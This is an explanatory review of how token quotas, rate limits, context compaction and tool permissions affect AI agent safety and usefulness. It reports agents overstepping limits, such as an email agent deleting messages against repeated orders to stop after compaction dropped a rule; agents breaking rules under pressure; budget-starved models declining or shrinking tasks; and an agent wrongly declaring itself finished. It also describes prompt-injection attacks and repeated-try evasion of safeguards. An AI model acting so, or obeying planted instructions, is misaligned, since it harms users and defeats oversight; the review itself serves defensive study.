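| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
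| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The programming results are consistent with the 25% gain, because most of the improvement comes before the usual budget runs out. The mathematics result comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

On the evidence above, a cap of 10 million tokens per task would remove about 8% of the short cyber tasks. It would also prevent a complete run of The Last Ones, which takes a human expert about 20 hours and which no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro would fall by perhaps slightly more than 0.3 points, and doctors would lose almost nothing. The loss on TerminalBench is unknown, because the runs stopped at 10 million tokens while all six models were still improving. A cap of 1 million tokens would cause much larger losses in programming and mathematics.

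The comparison makes the 10-million-token cap look better than it is. Some of the cyber work it prevents is useful, because defenders also need to find and exploit weaknesses in their own systems. The programming benchmarks also include few of the very long tasks that people now give to agents. AISI cites a test by the research group Epoch AI in which a model used up to 1 billion tokens to make progress on rebuilding existing software, a job that would have taken an engineer weeks. A 10-million-token cap would stop that job 1% of the way through its budget, whether or not the work was harmful, because a quota separates work only by length.

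A token quota blocks the longest tasks first, because the tokens a task needs grow with the time it takes a person. AISI compared 78 of its cyber tasks with 211 software tasks from the evaluation group METR, using the fewest tokens with which any model completed each task. A one-minute task needs thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. The fitted exponent is between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens. Individual tasks vary widely around this trend, and AISI has checked the trend only in these two fields.

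A deployer that limits tokens per task also has to recognise when several sessions belong to one task. McFadyen and colleagues split a fixed token budget across ten independent attempts and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. On the programming and mathematics benchmarks, ten short attempts beat one long attempt only when the total budget reached somewhere between 5 million and 30 million tokens, because each attempt needs enough tokens to make progress. Starting over in ten accounts is therefore a poor substitute for one long session. However, AISI's models worked from summaries of their own earlier work, and a user could presumably continue a task in a new account by bringing over such a summary and the files produced so far.

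A quota may be more useful for keeping a product within the conditions of its safety tests. AISI's illustration is a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million, an increase that could put it over a danger threshold. If the developer tests the model with the smaller budget but sells access to the larger one, the test understates the risk. The developer can either repeat the test with more tokens or limit users to the number it tested.

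### Why a fixed quota loosens

AISI estimated in February 2026 that the cyber time horizon, measured with a fixed limit of 2.5 million tokens, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. That is almost a sixfold increase per year. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded the trend. Within the same token limit, Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them. A quota that would have limited Claude Sonnet 4.5 to tasks of about 16 minutes in September 2025 would have allowed Mythos Preview to do a full day's expert work in April 2026.

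Newer models solve harder tasks and fail less often on those they can solve. They also used fewer tokens per solved task on four of the six benchmarks where McFadyen and colleagues compared this. Token use also varies among models of similar age. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) tested six models under caps of 1,000 tokens and up. Without a cap, their average use ranged from 4,844 to 18,099 tokens, and the more concise models tended to lose less accuracy as the cap tightened. The same quota therefore restricts a concise model less, and it also restricts users less if their language needs fewer tokens for the same text.

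Newer models have more to gain from extra tokens. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a study by government institutes from several countries, found that two unnamed models stopped improving on cyber tasks before 1 million tokens. One of them used up its 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failures on the harder benchmark, but doubling the limit made almost no difference because the model was repeating itself. A quota of 2.5 million would have withheld almost nothing from either model, whereas it withholds most of the 14-hour horizon from the best recent models. As models improve, a fixed quota can withhold a growing share of what they could do and still allow more than it did the year before.

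A deployer could keep tightening the quota to offset growth in the horizon. In AISI's figures for the best models, a 20-fold cut in tokens shortens the horizon about sevenfold. If that relation also held for smaller budgets, offsetting sixfold annual growth would require cutting the quota roughly 15-fold each year. Honest users with long tasks would face the same cuts.

### Telling an agent its budget

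AISI estimated the effect of smaller budgets from attempts that had plenty of tokens, but an agent that knows it is working under a tight limit might use its tokens better. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a placebo. Its agents repaired short Python programs by submitting a corrected version, learning how many hidden tests it had passed, and trying again. In the main experiment, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model made four attempts at each of 136 tasks under each condition. The cap was 1,532 tokens, enough for about two submissions.

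| Condition | Attempts that succeeded | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 73.5% | 13,720 |
| Cap, agent not told | 53.5% | 1,179 |
| Cap, agent told | 57.9% | 1,053 |
| Cap, agent given an unrelated sentence | 60.7% | 992 |

The cap lowered the success rate by 20 percentage points and cut the tokens used per success by a factor of about twelve. That second drop was so large because a quarter of the uncapped attempts never found a solution and ran until they hit a hidden limit of 40,000 tokens. A deployer that tracks only tokens per solved task would see a large improvement and miss the loss of more than a quarter of the successes.

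Telling the agent about the cap helped no more than a placebo, an irrelevant remark that the task was one of a batch of automated evaluations. Success rose from 53.5% to 57.9% when the agent was told about the cap, but this was 2.8 points lower than with the placebo (95% confidence interval for the difference, −6.2 to +0.7). A running countdown and an instruction to plan the work gave no worthwhile gain either.

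*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested web-search agents that were allowed a limited number of searches and page visits. Showing the agent how many remained after each use raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on a benchmark of hard-to-find facts from 12.6% to 14.6%. An agent limited to 10 searches and 10 page visits, but shown these counts, did as well as one allowed 100 of each without the counts, and cost 31% less.

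The two results may be compatible. Liu and colleagues' agents typically used only about 14 of their 100 searches, so they had many left to put to better use, while an agent with room for two submissions has little to plan. The tracker also came with advice on how to search at different budget levels, and there was no placebo, so some of the gain may have been unrelated to the budget.

Anthropic offers programmers a countdown of this kind. Its *Task budgets* describes the countdown as a hint rather than a hard cap, and warns that too small a budget can cause "refusal-like behavior". If Claude is given 20,000 tokens for a task that needs several hours of programming, it may decline the task, do a much smaller version, or stop early. A customer could easily mistake this for a safety refusal or a sign of a weak model.

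Agents are also poor at keeping to a token budget. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a small Qwen model used 433 tokens when asked to think for 256, and 735 when asked to think for 1,024. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), many agents used up a budget of 5 million tokens, and poor tracking of that budget explained some of the bad results. Another agent mistook a job with millions of items for one with 49, answered those, and declared itself finished with nearly 4.95 million tokens left. A deployer that wants a firm limit has to enforce it in software.

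### Quotas against runaway agents

Quotas can also limit the damage when an agent malfunctions on its own. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) documents 63 confirmed budget overruns by agents between 2023 and 2026, drawn from the public bug reports of 21 projects. The largest loss was about $2,150, and one Claude Code user lost $235 in four days. In a wider set of 110 reports, which adds feature requests and gaps that maintainers had acknowledged, the most common cause was an agent repeatedly retrying a failed action.

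The catalogue shows that such failures recur in independently built software, but it does not measure how common they are, because Khan searched for failures and people do not file bug reports about quotas that work.

How well a quota controls spending depends on how it counts usage. In Khan's tests, limits on the number of steps let spending reach roughly 14 times the intended dollar limit because the cost per step varies widely. Software that adds up the cost after each call allows one call too many. Reserving the highest likely cost before each call prevented overruns, although this is less reliable for reasoning models, whose hidden thinking can exceed the output limit. When several agents share a budget, each can read the same remaining balance and spend it. This happened in all 30 trials without coordination and in none of the trials with a properly locked counter.

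A quota suits this purpose. An agent stuck in a loop does nothing useful, so the user loses little when it is stopped, provided the limit is above what normal tasks need. Anthropic suggests measuring current use and starting from a budget that 99% of tasks stay within. But the losses in Khan's catalogue are bills. A quota may not prevent other kinds of harm, such as a deleted database, because it only limits how long an agent can run, and an agent can do that damage with very few tokens.

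### Shorter reasoning and safety

Deployers can easily save tokens by cutting the reasoning that many models write before they answer, but the models might then be less likely to notice that a request is harmful. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, compared four open models with reasoning on and off, using 2,500 harmful and 2,885 harmless prompts. For 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt, reasoning did not change whether the model refused or complied. No model became better at both refusing harmful requests and complying with harmless ones. With reasoning on, three models tended to comply more with both kinds of request, and the fourth tended to refuse more of both. The researchers also cut the reasoning short at various points and found that the first fifth usually settled the outcome.

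So for single questions, a cap on reasoning seems to change refusals little and in no predictable direction. Agents may be different. In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) argue that an agent short of time, steps or money may skip safety checks to finish its task. In their preliminary test on travel planning, agents broke more rules when sessions ran past 50 steps or tools became unreliable. Neither condition is a token quota, though, and some of their other scenarios set a rule directly against the goal, such as a ban on flights for a trip that requires flying. These experiments therefore don't test whether a tight quota makes agents careless, though the idea is plausible.

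*Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that training models to reason more briefly often made them less safe or less accurate about facts. This is weak evidence about token caps, because a cap at deployment leaves the model unchanged. Capping the safeguards is a more obvious hazard. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), three reasoning models acting as safety judges used their 16-token limit on thinking and returned blank verdicts, which a careless deployer might count as "safe".

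### Rate limits and repeated tries

A rate limit leaves each try as likely to succeed as before and reduces the number of tries. If each has a chance *p* of getting past a safeguard, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Take a safeguard that fails once in 1,000 tries and a limit of 100 tries per account per day:

| Accounts | Tries in a day | Chance of at least one success |
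|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 9.5% |
| 5 | 500 | 39.4% |
| 20 | 2,000 | 86.5% |
| 50 | 5,000 | 99.3% |

The limit still slows attackers down. An attacker with one account needs about a week for a 50% chance of success, while an attacker with 20 accounts needs about eight hours. An honest user with a lot of work has only one account and has to wait when they reach the limit.

The formula assumes that the tries are independent, so each has the same chance of success whatever happened before. This assumption can be badly wrong. Suppose that 1% of harmful requests get through one time in ten and the other 99% never do. The average is still one in 1,000, but 2,000 tries at a single request succeed for only about 1% of requests. But an attacker who learns from each failure does better than the formula predicts.

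Tests of ability suggest that a model's success depends on both luck and the task. Seah and colleagues tested two models on a cyber benchmark and found that one had mixed results across repeated attempts on 49% of the tasks, and the other on 57%. On the remaining tasks, each model either always succeeded or always failed. Attempts to evade a safeguard may follow a different pattern.

A rate limit becomes much stronger when failed tries can get an account banned. If each try also has a 5% chance of causing a ban, an account succeeds before it is banned only about 2% of the time, so an attacker needs around 50 accounts on average. The protection then depends mainly on how hard it is to open another account.

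Some users open many accounts to copy a model by training on its answers. The roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic reported in 2026 averaged some 670 exchanges each, which a busy legitimate customer could also reach. Every answer adds to the training material, so copying does not depend on a lucky try. To hold those accounts to 100,000 exchanges in total, Anthropic would have had to limit each one to about four.

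## Experiments on context caps and conversation length

Unlike a token quota, a context cap lets a long task continue, but the model can see less of the earlier text. The safety argument for a cap is that models and safeguards become less reliable as a conversation or task grows longer. There is good evidence for this, but the cap may also remove text that was keeping the model safe.

### Refusals in long contexts

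Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, gave four models simple agent tasks and added up to 200,000 tokens of padding. The tasks came from AgentHarm, a benchmark in which agents can use simulated tools, such as a search engine, for harmful purposes like fraud or for harmless ones. The researchers chose the easiest versions, with step-by-step instructions, so that a failure would reflect the length of the context and not the difficulty of the task. These are the results with random tokens placed after the task:

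| Model | Context window (tokens) | Success on harmless tasks | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1 million | Fell from 80% to 40% | Rose from about 5% to about 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million | Fell to zero | Fell from about 80% to 40% or less |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 | Fell by 10 points | Jumped near the model's limit |
| GPT-5 | 400,000 | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, not tested beyond | High throughout |

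(The paper gives two figures for Grok 4 Fast at 200,000 tokens: about 10% in the abstract, and half the original rate in the results.)

By the time Grok 4 Fast's refusals fell, it could no longer complete even harmless tasks. Its scores on harmful and harmless tasks both collapsed between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens of padding. GPT-4.1-nano completed only a third as many harmful tasks with the longest padding, partly because it refused more and partly because it had become worse at everything. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 became somewhat more dangerous, doing better on harmful tasks with up to 50,000 tokens of padding, possibly because it refused slightly less often.

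A cap well below the advertised window would therefore have made most of these agents more useful to both honest and dishonest users. The experiment gives little reason to expect that such a cap would reduce harm. It also used models that are now old, and its padding of random tokens is a harsher test than a real work history. GPT-4.1-nano performed better when the padding was ordinary prose.

### Classifiers on long texts

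Safeguards outside the model have a clearer problem with length. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, hid short harmful passages in harmless Wikipedia text and asked 15 openly available classifiers whether the whole was safe. (The count treats the strict and loose settings of some classifiers separately.)

| Length of text (words) | Average share of harmful texts caught |
|---|---|
| 256 | 73% |
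| 1,024 | 61% |
| 4,096 | 44% |
| 16,384 | 31% |
| 32,768 | 23% |

Detection falls in longer texts mainly because the harmful passage is diluted. When the researchers filled the whole text with copies of the passage, detection fell by only 18 points between the shortest and longest texts, instead of about 50. Harmful passages were also harder to catch in the middle of a text than at either end.

A context cap could reduce dilution, but it would have to be very tight. The classifiers had already lost 29 points at 4,096 words, and a cap at that length would rule out most work with long documents. Choosing a better classifier would help more. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-SafeGuard still caught 69% of harmful texts at 32,768 words, more than the average classifier caught at 1,024. WildGuard caught 86% of the shortest texts but almost none of the longest.

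A deployer can also leave the user's context alone and split only the copy that the classifier reads. The classifier then checks each piece separately and flags the whole text if it flags any piece. On six classifiers, this raised a score that penalizes both missed detections and false alarms from 65 to 82 out of 100. It used 1.44 times as many tokens as usual for the shortest texts and 2.94 times as many for the longest. The false alarm rate rose from 16.9% to 29.4%, because every additional piece is another chance to make a mistake. The classifiers flagged 75% of safe 32,768-word texts when the pieces were 64 words long, and 35% when they were 512 words long.

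Where harmful requests are rare, a near doubling of false alarms can easily outweigh better detection. False alarm rates would probably be lower in ordinary use, since the safe passages came from safety benchmarks, some of which deliberately include harmless requests that look dangerous. A second method, which adjusts the classifier's internal attention, raised false alarms only to 21.9%, but it recovered less of the lost detection and requires access to the classifier's inner workings.

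### Long conversations

OpenAI has acknowledged a similar weakness in ChatGPT, writing in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long exchanges. In the company's example, ChatGPT correctly suggests a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages gives an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI did not say how often this happened. The Decoder later reported the company's claim that an updated model was over 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations.

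Ending conversations early may help if safety training wears off over many messages, and some limits on minors' use of companion chatbots go further. But a new conversation also starts without the earlier warning signs. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), a request that looks ordinary by itself can mean something very different after signs of distress, which may be in a separate conversation. OpenAI therefore gave ChatGPT more memory in such cases. A model writes short factual notes about serious safety concerns, which ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses only when relevant.

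In OpenAI's tests of long single conversations, its updates improved safe responses by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. Across several conversations, the gains for GPT-5.5 Instant were 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary answers with and without the notes. OpenAI did not publish the rates behind these percentages, so it is unclear how often ChatGPT still fails. Even so, the results count against short memory as a safeguard for people in crisis.

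An outside experiment found that models also lose track of users' own rules over many turns. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) joined real ChatGPT conversations into histories of about 100,000 tokens, with an average of 257 user messages. It added a rule to the first message and ended each history with a question that had two possible answers, only one of which followed the rule. Given the whole history, the open model gpt-oss-120b chose the rule-following answer 59% of the time, compared with 51% when there was no rule. When the researchers shortened the history and put the rule just before the question, the figure was about 94%. The model could therefore follow the rule, but the rule had little effect from 100,000 tokens back. A single real conversation might be easier, because these histories combined many people's chats and kept changing subject.

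### What compaction drops

Wang and colleagues also measured how often cutting or summarising the older text removed a side constraint, an instruction that leaves the goal unchanged but limits how the model may pursue it. They used 15 constraints, such as a ban on sending emails without involving the user, each stated once at the start of the session. The histories were 100,000 tokens long, or 220,000 for GPT-5.4-mini.

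| What remains of the history | Kept, tool use | Kept, web research | Kept, chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last five turns only | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Text with the less important words deleted | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Summary by gpt-oss-120b | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| The same, with a prompt that asks for constraints | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0% |
| Summary by GPT-5.4-mini | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| The same, with a prompt that asks for constraints | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |
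| Separate list of rules kept by a small model | 93.7% | 95.1% | 90.3% |

Two smaller models that wrote summaries kept 1% to 13% of the constraints. The paper's headline average of 17% includes two methods that kept almost nothing. The average for summaries alone is about 23%, which is still poor. In a further test, no method kept more than 28.6% of 126 constraints that occurred naturally in programming tasks.

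Users can improve the odds a little by marking a rule as important or by repeating it, although the benefit of repeating it levelled off after about 30 repetitions.

Compaction loses fewer rules when the history is shorter, but a lower context cap means more rounds of compaction, which could cancel the benefit. In the tool-use sessions, retention reached about 90% at best at 10,000 tokens. With the prompt that asks for constraints, gpt-oss-120b kept 59% of opening rules at 50,000 tokens and 36% at 100,000. If a 100,000-token session needed two summaries and each kept a rule 59% of the time, the rule would survive both about 35% of the time, roughly the same as with one summary at 100,000 tokens.

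Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested more capable models in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* and found that they lost instructions over repeated summaries. Their agents had to rebuild existing programs under three rules against cheating, including a ban on using the internet. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth.

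A case from February 2026 appears to show the consequences. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked the AI agent OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, but not to act without permission. In posts quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue said that this had worked on a small test inbox, but that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost the instruction. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, she reported that the agent tried to delete emails despite repeated commands to stop. It is less clear how many emails were lost, although a speaker quoted by Fortune (2026) said that the whole inbox was gone. The compaction explanation depends on Yue's own account, and she had not ruled out that a leftover instruction to be proactive played a part.

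Wang and colleagues recreated the situation with gpt-oss-120b and the summary prompt that OpenClaw uses. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. Afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30, and in 28 of those the summary had lost the rule. This makes the explanation of what happened to Yue's inbox believable, but does not prove it. Repeating the rule immediately after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unauthorized deletions from 30 to 13, so restoring a lost rule does not always prevent them. In one session the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them.

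Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested seven models on nine tasks in which the user eventually asks for something that an earlier rule forbids. No model broke a rule that was still in view. After one round of compaction, they broke 30% of the rules on average, ranging from none for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. When the software added the rule back word for word after each compaction, a method called pinning, violations returned to zero. Chen kept the summaries very short, so a system that allows longer ones should do better. In a separate test, violations rose from 7% to 28% as the limit on the summary shrank from 300 words to 15.

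The type of rule also mattered. Compaction raised violations of company-specific rules, such as a spending limit, from zero to 50%. Violations rose by only 6 percentage points for actions that models already tend to refuse, such as disclosing a customer's social security number. Compaction left the system message, which holds the deployer's standing instructions, intact, so the rules in it were not lost. A deployer can therefore protect its own rules fairly easily by putting them there, but rules that a user adds during a session are much more likely to be lost.

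*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that rewriting the text, not shortening it, causes the loss. It cites an experiment in which replacing old observations with placeholders solved as many programming tasks as summarizing them, at lower cost. However, Salle and colleagues point out that both methods kept the original task instructions, so neither could lose them. Keeping only the last five turns rewrites nothing, yet it lost almost every rule in the tests by Wang and colleagues. The decisive factor is whether the remaining text includes the rule.

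### The limit on any summary

Better summaries could solve part of this problem, but no summary can keep everything. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) compares compaction to Alice reading the whole history and sending Bob one note of limited length. Bob then receives a question and has to answer it from the note alone. Since Alice has to write the note before anyone knows the question, it must contain enough information for every question that might come.

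Tirmazi and colleagues prove that the smallest adequate summary is exactly as long as the shortest adequate note. Mathematicians have already worked out that length for many kinds of question. Suppose the history contains a list of *N* items, and the questions ask whether a particular item was on it. A note that never misses a listed item, and wrongly says yes to a fraction ε of the others, needs at least

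N × log₂(1/ε) bits.

For 15,000 web addresses and a false-alarm rate of 1%, that is about 100,000 bits.

Tirmazi and colleagues gave such a list to Anthropic's compaction service, running Claude Opus 4.8, and told it in advance what the questions would be. It wrote summaries of about 14,000 bits. Using only these summaries, the model got 51% to 56% of the questions wrong, no better than guessing. With the full list in context, it got 2% wrong. By the researchers' formula, the model would get about 26% wrong even with an ideal summary of that size. The size of the summary therefore accounts for roughly half of the errors. The rest arose because the summary described the general character of the list instead of recording its contents efficiently.

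The theorem does not explain why systems lose standing rules. Chen needed only about 47 tokens to pin a rule, so the context had plenty of room for it. Deployers can fix that loss by pinning the rules, which takes few tokens, but they cannot fix the loss of thousands of separate details in the same way.

### One task handled three ways

Suppose an assistant has worked through 100,000 tokens of a company's correspondence. At the start, the user told it to draft emails but never send them, and now the user asks it to let a colleague know about a delay. The results of Wang and colleagues for tool-use sessions give a rough idea of how often gpt-oss-120b would respect such a rule:

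| Arrangement | What the model reads | Choices that respect the rule |
|---|---|---|
| No rule, for comparison | 100,000 tokens | 46% |
| Long window | 100,000 tokens, including the rule | 65% |
| Hard cut-off | The last five turns | 48% |
| Summary without pinning | A few hundred tokens | 54% to 61% |
| Compaction with the rule pinned | The shortened text and the rule | 96% |

The model again chose between two answers, so its result with the hard cut-off is about what chance would give. The last figure is an average over several compaction methods, with a small model picking out the rules to pin. The pattern was similar when the model could write freely and use tools. It followed the rule 73% of the time with the full history, 32% with a summary, and almost always when the rule came after the summary.

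Pinning also saves tokens. Over 50 more steps, the assistant rereads at least 5 million tokens of history with the long window, and about 32,000 with a pinned 630-token summary. However, pinning can lose details. If a later email depends on the exact terms a customer proposed, the long window still contains them, while the other arrangements work only if the assistant can find the original message again.

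Repeating the rule near the end of a long window might combine both strengths. Hadeliya and colleagues found that performance fell more slowly when the padding came before the task, which left the instructions close to the end.

### Which tasks lose most

A context cap can have little effect on performance in programming and similar tasks, because the agent saves its work in files and can reread them. Salle and colleagues triggered compaction at various points between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. Compacting earlier made no measurable difference to the performance of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both have windows of about a million tokens. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller window, scored about 0.60 out of 1 on reproducing research papers with the later triggers, but only 0.38 with the earliest. The tests covered only a few tasks, including three papers and two programs, so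 they could have missed smaller losses.

In interactive work, more of the important information exists only in the conversation. When Salle and colleagues examined real programming sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone around six times as often as descriptions of what to build. A benchmark with a fixed goal and no user would not measure this loss. Agents can recover some lost information, but according to *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026), coding agents use extra tokens and time rediscovering what an aggressive summary removed. Under a token quota, those extra tokens would come out of the user's allowance.

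The largest losses are likely in tasks where any one of many details may turn out to matter. For example, an agent might list every outside package a program uses and later have to check the list against newly discovered security flaws. Tirmazi and colleagues show that a summary detailed enough to get every such check right would take up essentially as much space as the list. The agent therefore has to keep the list in a file, or the cap has to be high enough for the list to fit.

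## Experiments on restricting tools and permissions

Tool restrictions limit what a model can do outside the conversation, whereas token quotas and context caps limit how long it works and how much it reads. Many experiments on tool restrictions count both the attacks a restriction stops and the ordinary tasks it disrupts, so they come closer than most experiments on restrictions to measuring benefits and drawbacks together.

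### Prompt injection

Prompt injection works because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and has no formal way to tell them apart. An attacker can plant instructions in anything the model reads, such as a hotel review, an invoice or an email. If the model can only write an answer, the worst result is usually a wrong or misleading one, but if it can also send messages or make payments, the attacker may be able to use those abilities too.

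*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that arrived by email. The tasks are to summarise recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack, a workplace chat service. One of those emails contains an order to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The list and the order both reach the agent as email text, and both call for actions the user never mentioned. The agent can obey the order and still finish the user's task, so the user may not notice anything wrong.

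The damage can be large because agents usually have access to every connected tool at all times, as *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) points out. In *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, Alhindi (2026) describes an attack on an agent that was reading public bug reports on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. One report contained instructions to copy data from private projects into a public one. The agent did so, because the same access token covered both.

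Meta's "Rule of Two" is a rough guide to which agents are at risk. Under the rule, an agent should be able to do at most two of the following: read untrusted text, access private data, and change things or send information out.

### How the restrictions work

Most tool restrictions apply the principle of least privilege, which gives a program only the authority it needs to do its job. An agent that summarises email needs to read messages but not to send them.

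An allow-list names what an agent may do and blocks everything else. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) describes a check that compares each tool call with lists of permitted folders, commands and web domains before the call runs. In Yu's design model, the benefits are security and safety, and the drawback is reduced capability.

A sandbox is a closed environment where the agent works, with its own files and only the outside connections that the deployer opens. The agent can act freely inside it, and its mistakes do not affect the rest of the computer unless the sandbox has a flaw.

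An approval prompt makes the software stop before a sensitive action and ask the user for permission. This handles cases that nobody thought to list, but it works only if the user reads the prompt.

### AgentDojo and the tool filter

The standard test for these restrictions is *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which has 97 tasks set in a simulated office, chat service, travel agency and bank. Combining the tasks with attackers' goals gives 629 attack cases. In one case, the agent has to pay a bill, but an attacker has planted instructions to send the attacker as much money as possible. Software then checks the simulated world for whether the agent finished the task and whether the attacker succeeded. The researchers did not use a language model as judge because the planted text might fool it too.

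GPT-4o, then a leading model, completed 69% of the tasks without an attack. Attacks against it succeeded in 47.7% of cases in the main comparison and 57.7% in a later one. Adding a tool filter reduced attack success to 7.5%. Before reading any outside text, the model listed the tools it needed for the task, and the software removed the rest.

The filter also didn't seem to reduce task completion. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recalculated the results for 76 of the tasks from published logs. The agent completed 69.7% of them with the filter and 67.1% without it. Another defense, a classifier that aborted the task when it found planted instructions, stopped nearly as many attacks, but completion fell to 42.1%.

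However, in 17% of the attack cases, the tools needed for the user's task are also enough for the attack, so the filter cannot block it. The filter also fails when the agent cannot know in advance which tools it will need. In the to-do list example, the agent would have to choose its tools before reading the list.

### Finer controls

CaMeL, published in 2025 and short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, has the same first author as AgentDojo. It separates planning from reading, as *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) and *CaMeLoT* (2026) explain:

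1. A "privileged" model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short computer program.
2. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts whatever the plan needs, such as an account number.
3. An interpreter runs the program and records where each piece of data came from and who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, a policy checks these records and allows or denies the call.

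A planted instruction therefore cannot add a step to the plan. If it supplies a false account number instead, the policy can block the payment because the number came from an untrusted source. Tracking the source of data in this way is called information-flow control.

Progent, Shi and colleagues' system, leaves the agent unchanged and checks every call against rules about the tool and its inputs. For example, a rule might let the agent send Slack messages only to the user's own account. A language model writes the rules from the user's request and proposes changes to them as the agent works. Conventional software then determines whether each change narrows or widens the agent's permissions. Changes that narrow them take effect automatically, while changes that widen them need approval.

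Several systems from 2026 enforce limits at other points. *NOMOS* turns a written policy into a gate that checks each call. *Kairos* enforces security at the boundary between the agent and the system it acts on. *aiAuthZ* routes calls through a separate gateway with a strict allow-list. *SPA* has the agent plan before it reads outside text, and can add information-flow control. Alhindi runs the agent on seL4, a small operating-system kernel that blocks any function the task doesn't need. seL4 has been mathematically proven correct in certain configurations, but not in the one used in the experiment.

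The table shows AgentDojo results with and without each restriction. The models, attacks and task selections differ between rows, so results can be compared fairly only within a row. The CaMeL figures come from *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system and includes no unrestricted agent in that comparison.

| Restriction | Source | Attacks succeeding, without | Attacks succeeding, with | Ordinary tasks done, without | Ordinary tasks done, with |
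|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool filter | *Least-Privilege Auditing* | – | 6.5% | 67.1% | 69.7% |
| Tool filter | *NOMOS* | 46.5% | 11.8% | 79.2% | 58.3% |
| Gate on each call | *NOMOS* | 46.5% | 0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| CaMeL | *SecureClaw* | – | 0% | – | 29.9% |
| Information-flow control, added to planning first | *SPA* | 0.4% | 0% | 53.0% | 29.0% |
| Rules on tools and inputs | Shi and colleagues | 39.9% | 1.0% | little change | little change |
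| Only the functions the task needs | Alhindi | 48% | 7% | 68% | 58% |
| Enforcement at the system boundary | *Kairos* | 47.0% | 2.7% | 82.7% | 85.1% |
| Strict allow-list | *aiAuthZ* | 0% | 0% | 100% | 80% |

### Where the lost tasks come from

Restrictions that block attacks about equally well can differ greatly in how much they reduce an agent's usefulness. *CT0* (2026) compared two guard models on 32 AgentDojo tasks, 23 of which the agent completed without a guard. One guard cut successful attacks from 16 to 4 out of 64, but the agent then completed only 13 tasks. With the other guard, 2 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 22 tasks. A deployer that tracked only attack success would consider both guards good, although the first falls well short of the safety-usefulness frontier.

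The two results for the tool filter come from different tasks, so they don't contradict each other. In the *NOMOS* experiment, the filter kept the agent from completing more than a quarter of the tasks it could otherwise do, because removing a tool for the whole task also removed its legitimate uses. The gate, which judged each call separately, stopped every attack and reduced task completion by less than half as much as the filter did.

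Estimates for CaMeL also vary. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that it performs tasks about as well as an undefended agent, but in the rerun it completed 29.9% of tasks, while SecureClaw completed 60.8%. Competitors adapted CaMeL for that comparison, so the result may understate its performance. But in the *SPA* experiment, information-flow control also cut completed tasks by almost half, while removing the last 4 successful attacks out of 949. About 53% of the trials stopped at an integrity check, typically because the plan would have passed untrusted text to a sensitive tool. Many useful tasks require passing such text. To pay a bill, for example, an agent has to take the amount and account number from a document that someone else wrote.

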